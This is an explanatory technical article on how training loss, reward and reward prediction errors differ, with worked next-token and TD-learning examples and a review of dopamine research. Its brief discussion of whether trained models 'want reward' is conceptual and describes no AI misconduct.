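# Training loss, reward and reward prediction errors inside a neural network: why none implies the others

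## Three quantities that are easily taken for one another

Training loss, reward and reward prediction error are three quantities that appear in research on artificial neural networks. A training loss measures how far a network's output was from the correct one, and training software uses it to adjust the network. A reward is a number that a scoring rule gives to an action or a whole answer. A reward prediction error, or RPE, is how much better or worse things went than an estimate of future reward had implied. Each is a single number related to learning, so people may loosely call any of them "the error" or "the reward signal".

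A network can be trained on a loss with no reward involved, and it can improve through rewards without ever computing a reward prediction error. People who miss this tend to infer what happens inside a network, and sometimes what it wants, from how it was trained. Whether such an inference holds depends on which numbers change the particular network, where reward enters (if it does), and what the network itself computes.

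### Weights, activations and the backward pass

A neural network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units, and they persist from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The forward pass is the computation of these activations layer by layer, from input to output.

In language model training, a separate program compares the model's output with the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the training text. It usually measures the error as the next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so a higher probability means a smaller loss. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The resulting list of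 slopes is the loss gradient. The program then moves each weight a small step against its slope and goes on to the next piece of text.

No step in this sequence feeds the gradient into the network. The program computes the gradient after the forward pass, and the next forward pass starts from new text and slightly different weights. The change in the weights is the only trace the gradient leaves. The training signal, meaning the numbers the program uses to compute the weight update, can therefore be something the network cannot read. When people run the model after training, the software normally computes no loss or gradient. The weights are frozen, so anything that looks like learning has to happen in the activations.

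In one early machine, a person did the job of the training program. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described a pattern classifier called Adaline. The operator entered a crude letter on a four-by-four array of toggle switches and set one more switch to the desired output. A meter then showed the error. The operator turned seventeen knobs, one for each switch in the array and one for the threshold, so that each removed a seventeenth of the error, and moved on to the next pattern. Widrow and Hoff wrote that this routine "requires no thought on the part of the operator". The knob settings were the weights. The operator used the error to adjust them, but the circuit never received the error as an input. Widrow and Hoff called the part that predicts the "worker" and the part that adjusts it the "boss", which in current systems are the network and the training program.

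A designer can choose to feed an error or a reward into a network as an extra input, but neither kind of training includes this automatically.

### Reward, value, RPE and advantage

The next-token loss can only be computed when there is a right answer to compare with. Often there is only a judgment of how well things went. Byrnes's *Big picture of phasic dopamine* compares the two situations to ways of handing back a multiple-choice test. The teacher can mark the correct option on each question, or write only a grade at the top. Reward is like the grade, because it doesn't show which answer would have been better. (Byrnes later flagged important errors in the post, mostly about neuroanatomy, which the comparison doesn't depend on.)

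Reinforcement learning is training that works from such grades. The common methods for training a network to act still use gradients. The program computes how each weight affects the probability of the action the network took, and uses this gradient to change the weights. The reward helps determine how far, and in which direction, the change pushes that probability.

Raw reward is a rather crude multiplier because, when every answer scores well, a good score barely distinguishes one answer from another. Training programs therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score of several attempts, and the remainder is the advantage. An answer with a fairly high reward can have a negative advantage if the other attempts scored higher.

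Value is the total future reward expected from a given situation. A chess position, for example, has a value before anyone wins or loses. Many systems train a critic to estimate value, either as a separate network or as an additional output of the same one.

The RPE compares such an estimate with what happened next. Byrnes gives the example of a chess player who seems to be in a very bad position, with the queen exposed. After one move and the opponent's reply, the position is very good. No reward has arrived, since the game isn't over, but the RPE is positive because the earlier estimate was too low. A fully predicted reward, by contrast, produces an RPE of zero. The usual formula for an RPE, the temporal-difference (TD) error, adds the reward just received to the value of the new situation (slightly discounted, because it lies in the future) and subtracts the value of the old one.

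An advantage and an RPE look alike because both subtract an expectation from a result, and some methods use a TD error as the advantage. Even then, the training program may do the subtraction outside the network that acts, so an RPE in training doesn't imply that there is one in the network.

### One form of rule, many targets

The confusion is understandable because three well-known learning rules, from engineering, animal psychology and computer science, all change an estimate in proportion to a target minus a prediction.

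Widrow and Hoff's rule is the simplest. The prediction is the circuit's weighted sum, and the target is whatever output the operator has set. Rescorla and Wagner arrived at the same form in 1972 from experiments on conditioning. One finding they had to explain was blocking. If a light already signals a shock, and the experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before the shock, the animal learns little about the tone. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) recounts that the psychologist Leon Kamin suspected animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, an outcome can support only a limited amount of association, proportional to its intensity, and all the cues present must share it. The light already has nearly all of it, so the gap between target and prediction is close to zero and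 the tone gains almost nothing. The two rules are mathematically equivalent. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) credits Widrow and Hoff with first describing the rule as a procedure for networks.

The third rule deals with predictions whose outcomes are known only later. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, imagines a weatherman who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he puts the chance at 50 percent and on Tuesday at 75. The older rules can't correct Monday's forecast until Saturday. On Tuesday, a temporal-difference (TD) method already raises the forecast for days like Monday, because it uses the later prediction as the target for the earlier one.

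The gap between Monday's forecast and Saturday's weather equals the sum of the daily changes in the forecast, including the last change from forecast to outcome. Sutton uses this to prove that, for predictors that are weighted sums, one version of TD learning makes the same total weight changes over a sequence as the Widrow-Hoff rule. Another version differs from that rule only in using the next prediction in place of the outcome, which Sutton describes as "the same learning mechanism, but with different errors". He also counts backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, as the same kind of update with a more complicated gradient.

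The targets still differ. In Adaline, the target was a meter reading. In conditioning, it may come from a shock, which is not a reward. Siegel and Allan describe experiments by Gluck and Bower in which the rule modelled how people sorted imaginary patients by disease, so the target was a diagnosis. Sutton says that TD methods can learn to predict arbitrary events, not only goal-related ones. A TD error is an RPE when the thing predicted is future reward, but a TD error in predicting Saturday's rain is a prediction error that involves no reward.

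The same 1960 report also describes a precursor of next-token prediction, a circuit that estimates the next sample of a signal from earlier samples, with knobs that can be adjusted to minimize the average squared error. It would be odd to look for a reward inside that circuit. Replacing the signal with text and the circuit with a very large network makes many more internal computations possible, but it does not turn the training error into an error about reward. The training also does not need an estimate of anything far off, because each prediction is scored against the very next token.

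What gives "prediction error" its flavour of reward is probably neuroscience, where the TD error became a celebrated account of dopamine.

### Four faulty inferences

Four steps in reasoning follow from running these quantities together:

1. Prediction error trained the network, so it has a reward prediction error inside.
2. Reward trained the network, so it has a reward prediction error inside.
3. The network has a reward prediction error inside, so reward must have trained it.
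4. The network has some such error inside, or some such error or reward trained it, so it wants reward.

A conclusion on this list may be true of a given network. What fails is the "so".

The first is an easy confusion of terms, because the same two words are used for both errors. The second does not follow because the training program can do all the scoring and subtracting itself, and a network can come to favour high-scoring actions without predicting any score. It is more plausible than the first, though, since a network that estimated value might act better as a result. On the third, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports a quantity resembling a TD error in a language model that, by the paper's account, had learned only to predict the next token.

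In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) describes once making the fourth inference. Ringer had pictured training as a system of incentives, in which a human gives the model reward for an action and the model then does what gets it more reward. In the usual setup, the model acts through a batch of episodes, and the training program then scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without giving any dog a biscuit.

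The comparison with breeding is helpful up to a point, but breeding selects among many animals, whereas gradient descent changes one network in small steps. A commenter on the essay also noted that designers can give the reward value to the model, although common methods do not. Ringer accepts that training might still produce a model with an internal goal that correlates closely with reward, but the presence of a reward in the code does not show that training has done so.

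The process that shaped a system need not be among the things the system considers. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives an example from evolution: a monk swears an oath of celibacy, using a brain that evolution optimized to promote reproduction.

"Wanting reward" also needs a testable definition. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Because this definition concerns choices, experiments can help test whether an agent meets it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to measuring reward-seeking.

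### Decodable, used, weight-changing

A report of a reward prediction error inside a network could mean that the error can be decoded from the network, that the network uses it, or that it changes the weights, and each claim requires different evidence.

Researchers often show that a quantity is decodable by training a probe, a small separate model that reads the quantity from the network's activations. Sometimes they look for a single unit or feature that rises and falls with it. Decodability is the weakest of the three claims, because a large network computes thousands of numbers for each token, and some of them will track many different facts about the input. Some may also track a closely related quantity. For instance, an unexpected reward in a game is also an unexpected piece of text, so a feature that registers general surprise could be mistaken for an RPE unless the researcher compares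 the two.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses the terms "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". These terms suggest a role that a probe alone cannot establish.

Showing that a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the effect. After finding their correlation, Demircan and colleagues switched off the feature that resembled a TD error while the model played a simple game for points, and its play got worse. As a control, they switched off the feature with the weakest correlation, which did not make the model's choices any less like those of a TD learner. The control matters because damage to almost any part of a network might worsen its play. Even a clean result leaves some doubt about whether the feature works as an RPE or has a related function.

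Whether a quantity changes the weights depends on the training program and can't be determined by looking at the activations. The language model in that experiment played with frozen weights, so its TD-like feature affected later choices within the game without changing any weights. In Adaline, the error on the meter changed all seventeen weights, but the circuit did not use that error to compute its sum.

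## One training step of a next-token predictor

Suppose a language model reads "She put the kettle on the" and only three tokens can come next. It gives "stove" a probability of 0.7, "table" 0.2 and "floor" 0.1. The next token in the training text is "table".

### From the probabilities to an error

The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of 0.2, which is 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the text had continued with "stove", the loss would have been 0.36 nats.

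The gradient starts at the logits, which are the scores the network's last layer produces, one for each token. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

In terms of the logits, the loss is the logarithm of that total minus the logit of "table", or 2.30 − 0.69. Raising any logit slightly increases the first term at a rate equal to that token's probability. Raising the logit of "table" also lowers the loss at a rate of 1 through the second term. The slopes are therefore 0.7 for "stove", 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "table" and 0.1 for "floor". *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the general rule that the gradient on the logits is the predicted probabilities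 minus the actual outcome, written as a list with a 1 for the token that occurred and a 0 for every other token.

Moving the logits directly against this gradient by one tenth of its size would change the probabilities to 0.674, 0.224 and 0.102 and cut the loss to 1.50. The probability of "floor" rises a little, although its logit falls, because the logit of "stove" falls much further.

### From the error to the weights

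The program can't take that step directly, because logits are activations. It has to change the weights that produced them.

In the last layer, each token has its own row of weights. The network computes a token's logit by multiplying each weight by the matching number in the hidden state (the list of activations from the layers below) and adding up the results. The slope for each weight is the token's error times the matching activation. If the hidden state were (2, −1), the slopes would be (1.4, −0.7) for the "stove" row, (−1.6, 0.8) for the "table" row and (0.2, −0.1) for the "floor" row. A step against these slopes moves the "table" row towards the hidden state and the other two rows away from it, so a similar hidden state will later produce a higher logit for "table". This is essentially Widrow and Hoff's rule again, with one Adaline for each token.

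The layers below also contributed to the logits. To compute slopes for their weights, the program first multiplies each token's row of weights by that token's error and adds up the rows. Here the sum is 0.7 times the "stove" row, minus 0.8 times the "table" row, plus 0.1 times the "floor" row. This sum is the gradient on the hidden state, the slope of the loss for each activation in it. The program then works backward through the layers in the same way. The slope for a weight is the gradient at the unit it feeds into, times the activation it carries. The program averages these slopes over a large batch of predictions before it changes any weight.

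A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while a hidden state usually has only a few thousand numbers, so much of the error does not reach the lower layers. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, estimate that 95 to 99 percent of the logit gradient's size is lost this way and argue that this makes training much less efficient. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes that this is harmful. His experiment cut down only the gradient going into the rest of the network, leaving the logits and the last layer's update unchanged, and he concludes that his results do not establish a harmful bottleneck. On either view, the lower layers still receive a list of thousands of numbers.

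### How this error differs from an RPE

An RPE is a single number that compares an outcome with a prediction. The error on the logits also compares an outcome with a prediction, but it has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and the entries always add up to zero. The training step does produce a single number, the loss, but the program computes it without subtracting an expected loss.

An RPE also has a good and a bad direction. Suppose a match report reads "After extra time, the home side had", and the model gives "won" and "lost" a probability of 0.2 each. Either word produces a loss of 1.61. The gradients differ, since one raises the logit of "won" and the other raises the logit of "lost". For a supporter of the home side, one word would be good news and the other bad, but no number in the training program corresponds to that difference.

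The loss and the gradient also behave differently once the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose texts containing the kettle sentence actually continue with "stove" 70 percent of the time, "table" 20 percent and "floor" 10 percent.

| Token that occurs | Probability | Loss (nats) | Gradient on the logits of "stove", "table", "floor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stove" | 0.7 | 0.36 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
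| "table" | 0.2 | 1.61 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| "floor" | 0.1 | 2.30 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) |
| Weighted average | | 0.80 | (0, 0, 0) |

Each text still produces a gradient on the logits, but over many texts these gradients cancel. The losses don't cancel, because they are never negative. Their average stays at 0.80 nats, the entropy of the three probabilities, which measures the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a perfect predictor. If the true frequencies were instead 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average gradient would be (0.2, −0.2, 0), and training would shift probability from "stove" to "table" until the predicted probabilities matched those frequencies.

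An RPE also averages to zero when the value estimate is right. The gradient resembles an RPE in this one respect, and the loss does not. People who look for an RPE in next-token training usually have the loss in mind, but a model can have a loss of 0.80 even when its predictions can't be improved.

### Fine-tuning rewritten as reinforcement learning

The best argument for treating this training as learning from reward is an exact algebraic result about supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further on example answers, using the same loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that the gradient of supervised fine-tuning equals a policy gradient, the kind used in reinforcement learning.

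A policy gradient is an average over answers that the model produces. For each answer, the program takes the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely (the gradient of its log-probability) and multiplies it by the reward. Fine-tuning appears to differ because it takes one reference answer, written by someone else, and moves the weights in the direction that makes that answer more likely.

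To convert one into the other, start with the fine-tuning direction and write it as a sum over all possible answers, where the reference answer has a coefficient of 1 and every other answer has a coefficient of 0. Then multiply and divide each term by the probability that the model gives to the answer:

sum over answers of: probability × (coefficient ÷ probability) × gradient of the log-probability

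A sum weighted by the model's probabilities is an average over answers sampled from the model. The expression is therefore a policy gradient in which the reference answer earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and the program multiplies each reward by 1 divided by the answer's probability.

The kettle example shows why the two sides match. If we treat "table" as a complete answer, a model that sampled its own answers would produce it one time in five, and each time the update would have a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The other four times, the reward would be zero and the model would not be updated. The average update per sample therefore equals one ordinary update towards "table".

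*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, by treating each token as a complete episode. It finds an "intrinsic reward" in the ordinary loss. The reward for the token that occurred is 1 divided by its predicted probability, and the reward for every other token is 0. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger wording, calling fine-tuning a special case of reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward.

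Wu, Zhou and colleagues used this algebra to change training. They multiplied each token's loss by the token's current probability, held fixed, to cancel the extra weight. In the kettle example, this shrinks the update to a fifth. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 31.6 percent with their method, and to 18.0 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of factual questions, however, their method lowered accuracy from 31.2 to 30.1 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.6 percent. This pattern can be explained without reference to reward, because the method makes only small corrections where the model gives the right answer a low probability, which is a poor way to teach it new facts.

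### What the algebra leaves open

The identity is correct, but it does not determine a unique reward. Only the product of reward and weight affects the gradient, and different researchers split that product differently. For "table", Wu, Zhou and colleagues use a reward of 1 and a weight of 5, while Wu, Wang and colleagues use a reward of 5. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the dataset's answers instead of the model's own samples and sets the advantage to 1 for every reference token. All three descriptions fit the same change in the model's weights, so we can't determine from that change which reward was "really" there.

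The extra weight in this description, one divided by the token's probability, doesn't make the error on the logits grow without limit. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that the weight cancels in the average. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 1,000, but the model would sample it only once in 1,000 attempts on average, so the slope on its logit is −0.999. Wu, Zhou and colleagues and Gan and colleagues, by contrast, blame the weight for excessively large gradients when the reference answer is improbable. Gradients on the model's parameters can still be large for other reasons.

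An RPE also requires subtracting an expected reward, and the program subtracts none. Li and colleagues show that subtracting a constant from the reward would not change the average gradient, because of the cancellation in the last row of the table above. In the version where "table" earns 5 and the other tokens earn 0, the expected reward is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and subtracting it gives +4 for "table" and −1 for "stove" and "floor". These numbers have the form of an RPE, but the expected reward is 1 for every model and every text, so there is nothing for a value estimate to learn. Ordinary training also never samples the guesses to which the +4 and −1 would apply.

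Subtracting an informative expectation from the reward takes extra computation. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts each problem twice, and the training program checks both answers and multiplies the loss on the reference solution by 1 minus the success rate. The 1 is the reference solution's reward, and the success rate estimates the reward the model would have earned by itself. The reference solution has no effect on the weights if both attempts succeed, and the update is half its usual size if only one does. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 57.4 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against 52.2 percent with standard fine-tuning, which keeps the multiplier at 1. Wen and colleagues say that the link they draw between the two kinds of training is not an algebraic identity.

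The reward is more than a way of rewriting the gradient when a model is fine-tuned on its own correct answers. The model attempts a set of problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the program fine-tunes the model on the rest. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that, when the answers come from the current model, this is equivalent to a basic policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from the size of the step. If three of ten answers pass, the policy gradient is three tenths of the fine-tuning gradient. The checker scored the model's own behaviour, and that score determined which examples were used for training, whereas nobody scored the model's behaviour when the kettle sentence was added to the training text.

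Wu, Zhou and colleagues say that their description of how the weights change after a prediction "serves solely as a theoretical lens". The forward pass is the same whether a researcher calls the update maximum likelihood or reinforcement learning. Neither name implies that the network's activations include a reward, an expected reward or the difference between them.

### How to make an RPE out of log-probabilities

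One can still build a genuine RPE from the same three probabilities. Suppose the reward is the log-probability of the token that occurs, and the episode ends there. The reward for "table" is then −1.61. Before the token arrives, the expected reward is the average log-probability under the model's own predictions, which is the negative of their entropy, −0.80. The RPE is the reward minus the expected reward, or −1.61 − (−0.80) = −0.81. The RPE would have been +0.45 for "stove" and −1.50 for "floor". The average of the three RPEs, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is zero.

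This quantity is a single number that compares a result with an expectation, and it has a better and a worse direction. But "better" means only "more predictable", so "won" and "lost" would give the same value if they were equally likely. Li and colleagues call this quantity the "entropy advantage". The entropy sets a probability threshold, here about 0.45, and the quantity is positive for any token above it.

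Ordinary training never computes it. The program needs only the loss, which is −1.61 with its sign reversed, and the gradient of the loss. Subtracting 0.80 from the loss as a constant would not change the gradient or the weight update.

If the program used the −0.81 as an advantage, it would multiply the direction that makes "table" more likely by a negative number. This would make "table" less likely even though it is the correct token, whereas ordinary training makes it more likely. If the model sampled its own tokens and the program trained it on this RPE, the already likely tokens would gain probability at the expense of the others, whichever token was correct.

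Li and colleagues use that effect on purpose. They fine-tune a model in the usual way and freeze the result, then train a small set of controls purely to lower the entropy of the predictions. These controls set how strongly the fine-tuning acts at each point in the network. On the same Qwen model, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.5 to 37.8 percent. When they trained the controls on the ordinary loss instead, the average reached only 16.2 percent. So a training signal of this kind can be very useful, but it is present only if someone adds it.

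Pretraining can also include a reward based on log-probabilities. In *RLP* (2025), an experimental method, the model writes a short thought before predicting the next token. The reward is the log-probability of the true token given the thought, minus its log-probability under a baseline that predicts without a thought.

### Surprise in the activations

We can't infer from this what a trained network computes while it runs. After the prediction, "table" becomes the next input, and the network can still use the activations from the previous position. It therefore has the information needed to compute how improbable "table" was, even with frozen weights and no training program.

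G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such quantities in Llama-3.1-70B, both in the base model, which had only next-token pretraining, and in a version trained further as an assistant. They grouped the activations in one layer by the surprise of the incoming token (its negative log-probability under the model's previous prediction) and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high surprise. They also found such a curve for "excess surprise", which is surprise minus entropy. For "table" that would be 1.61 − 0.80 = 0.81, the constructed RPE with its sign reversed.

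The match with training is not exact. Surprise minus entropy averages zero on the model's own samples, because the expected surprise then equals the entropy. On other text, it averages zero only if the model's probabilities fit that text.

G. and Lindsey then tested which quantities the network uses. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise end of the curve raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards the low end reduced it. A similar push along a curve for the entropy of the upcoming prediction hardly changed the output, although that quantity was just as easy to read from the activations. They did not push along excess surprise, so the evidence that the network uses it is more indirect. Across many contexts, the relative change in entropy from one prediction to the next was roughly proportional to how far the token's surprise exceeded the entropy.

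So at least one next-token predictor computes an error about its own earlier prediction and uses it. The error is about text, so unlike the TD-like feature that Demircan and colleagues found in a Llama model playing for points, it would be the same for "won" and "lost" if the two were equally likely. Its measured effect was on the spread of the next prediction, and the weights did not change.

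## A value learner and the dopamine neuron: where the training error is a reward prediction error

When a network learns to predict future reward, the error that trains it is a reward prediction error. A critic learns this way and, on the standard account in neuroscience, so do parts of the brain. A training program computes the error for the critic, whereas neurons compute it in the brain.

### One update of a value estimate

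Suppose a program is learning to play a simple game and gives the current position a value of 0.5. It makes a move, receives no reward and reaches a position that it values at 0.8. With a discount of 0.9, the TD error is

reward + discount × next value − old value = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22

The new estimate may be wrong too, so the program moves the old estimate only part of the way toward it. With a learning rate of 0.1, it adds 0.022 to the value of the old position, which becomes 0.522. If the move had earned a reward of 1, the error would have been 1.22.

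If the program keeps its values in a table, the update ends there. A critic computes its values from weights, so the program has to change the weights. It treats 0.72 (the discounted value of the new position) as the correct answer and takes half the squared difference from the critic's output as the loss, which gives 0.0242. The slope of this loss with respect to the output is −0.22, the TD error with its sign reversed. By the chain rule, each weight then changes by

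learning rate × TD error × slope of the value output for that weight

In the simplest critic, the value is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the slope of the value with respect to each weight is the input that weight multiplies. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.3 and 0.4, so the value is 0.5. The update adds 0.022 to the first weight and 0.011 to the second. The new value is 0.5275, slightly more than in the table, because both weights changed.

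The 0.8 came from the same critic, so changing the weights also changes the target. The program holds the target fixed when it computes the update, so the update is only part of the true gradient of the squared error.

Even in this case, the loss is not the RPE. An error of −0.22 would produce the same loss of 0.0242, although it would mean that the outcome was worse than expected. The RPE appears in the gradient of the loss with respect to the critic's output.

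### Where the subtraction happens

The critic produced 0.5 for one position and 0.8 for the next. The training program stored both numbers and used them with the reward from the game to calculate the reward prediction error. The critic's activations have to represent value, because value is its output, but they don't have to represent the error. A critic that receives only one position at a time couldn't compute the error, since it has neither its previous estimate nor the reward. A critic with a memory might be able to, but the training method doesn't require it.

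Many systems also have an actor, a separate network that chooses the moves. The program can use the same 0.22 as the advantage when it updates the actor, but the actor need not receive the value or the error as an input. So a researcher who probes a trained critic should expect to find value there, but would need separate evidence that either network represents an RPE.

### The monkeys and the juice

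TD learning produces a distinctive pattern of errors when a cue regularly comes before a reward. Suppose a light comes on and, after a pause, a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. All values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5 and, for simplicity, there is no discount. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value just before it stays near zero. The table shows the TD error at each moment.

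| Trial | Light comes on | Pause begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, only the pause gains value, because it comes directly before the juice. On the second, the light gains value from the pause. After enough trials, the whole error occurs when the light comes on, because nothing predicts the light and everything after it goes as expected.

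The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded something like this in monkeys before he had a theory for it. *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021) recounts that he was studying how neurons that release dopamine contribute to movement. He expected them to fire as a monkey reached for a treat in a box, but they fired when the door sprang open and went silent once the monkey was used to getting the same treat. The mathematician Peter Dayan, who was looking for real-world evidence of the RPE, recognized it in these recordings.

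Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the recordings with a TD model that used the weight update above. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time. These results correspond to the first and last two rows of the table.

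Each kind of response occurred in 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons. The neurons reacted the same way to apple and juice, as expected of a signal that reduces everything to a single number. They did not fire such bursts for a puff of air to the hand, but they responded briefly to new stimuli, which the simple model doesn't predict. A firing rate can't be negative, so these neurons can only express a negative error as a dip below their resting rate. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that this leaves less room for negative errors than for positive ones.

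Other laboratories have found the pattern in several species. In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) measured it in the noses of healthy people. As people learned, the dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue, whether the reward was a drink or money.

### One signal with two jobs

According to Schultz and colleagues, a nervous system that uses a TD error would need a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted value, and a place to add the two. The sum must then reach the areas that make the predictions, in a form that can change their connections. For a critic, the training program supplies all of this from outside the network. In the 1997 model, dopamine neurons add the reward and the change in predicted value, and their widely branching fibres carry the sum to the connections that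 need to change.

Many of those fibres end in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how, after an unexpected reward, the extra dopamine there acts on cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor, strengthening the inputs that were active just beforehand. This is a rough biological counterpart of multiplying the error by the input.

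Recordings alone could not show that dopamine causes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a test in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats. The rats then learned about a new cue, even though a cue they had already learned would normally have blocked that learning. In other experiments, briefly switching dopamine neurons off had the effect of a negative prediction error.

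Dopamine affects what an animal does in the moment as well as what it learns. Schultz and colleagues proposed both roles in 1997, and Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that short bursts of dopamine directly drive an animal's response to a cue.

On the standard account, the same physical signal is part of the brain's ongoing activity, influences behaviour and changes connections. Adaline's "boss" was an operator outside the circuit, whereas the brain's is a group of cells that an electrode can record like any others. The critic's 0.22 exists only in the training program, so a system that learned from reward need not have an RPE among its activations, even though someone who takes the brain as the model will naturally expect one. The "dopamine neurons" that Xu and colleagues describe in language models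 do not change any weights, so they share at most the activity pattern of the biological ones.

### A circuit that computes a temporal difference

For almost thirty years, nobody knew how the brain does the subtraction. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, traced an important part of the mechanism in experiments on 74 mice.

Natural rewards set off learning all over the brain, so the researchers first replaced the reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. A mouse smelled one of two odours. After one of them, on 75 percent of trials, the researchers used light to activate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. They adjusted the light to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would. In the five mice given this treatment, dopamine gradually began to rise at that odour and to dip when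 the expected stimulation did not come. Both effects were small, about 5 percent of the response to unexpected water.

The training also made accumbens cells with D1 receptors respond more strongly to the odour that came before the stimulation, and they did not respond to the dopamine itself. This is roughly how a value estimate should behave.

Campbell and colleagues then tested whether these cells could produce the error. In mice that had learned nothing about the odours, they activated the D1 cells directly in seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and upward and downward ramps. If the activity of these cells stands for value, a TD learner should show a positive error when the activity starts and a negative one when it stops, and dopamine followed this pattern.

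The steady trains allowed a finer test of whether dopamine behaves like a TD error or only detects change. A change detector would return to baseline while the input stayed constant, but a TD error would stay slightly negative because the discount shrinks the later value. With a constant value of 0.8 and a discount of 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, and a larger value makes it more negative. Dopamine did settle below baseline during steady stimulation, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger.

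A simple filter predicts dopamine release by adding the most recent activity of the D1 cells and subtracting their activity from slightly earlier. It accounted for 81 percent of the variance in data the researchers had not used to fit it. They estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second from the firing of the dopamine neurons, meaning that a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier study had found 0.56, but another had found about 0.9.

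The last experiment returned to natural rewards. Mice learned that an odour predicted water, and the researchers then silenced the accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to the odour shrank, the response to predicted water grew, and the response to unpredicted water stayed about the same. This pattern should occur if the drug removes part of the expectation that the circuit normally subtracts.

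Since the circuit worked in mice without this training, the subtraction seems to be built in, like the line of code that computes a critic's TD error, which a programmer writes before training starts. If a language model computes something like a TD error in its activations, however, it must have learned to do so.

The study does not establish how much of ordinary learning depends on this circuit. The odour experiment produced only small effects. Costa, who was not involved, said in Mesa's *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (2026) that showing an effect on the animals' choices would strengthen the case. Naoshige Uchida, whose team did the work, said there that they do not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

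### Is the dopamine signal really an RPE?

Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think the field is about to revise the theory substantially or abandon it.

The table above fits the start and end of training better than the middle. It lets the error at the light grow only as the later errors shrink, but according to *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, the real response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades. Timekeeping is another problem. The 1997 model gives the light a separate input, with its own weight, for every moment after it comes on, and Schultz and colleagues admit that almost nothing is known about how a brain might do this. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, a leading critic, argues in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to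 reward* that no animal could keep such a clock for every cue that might turn out to matter.

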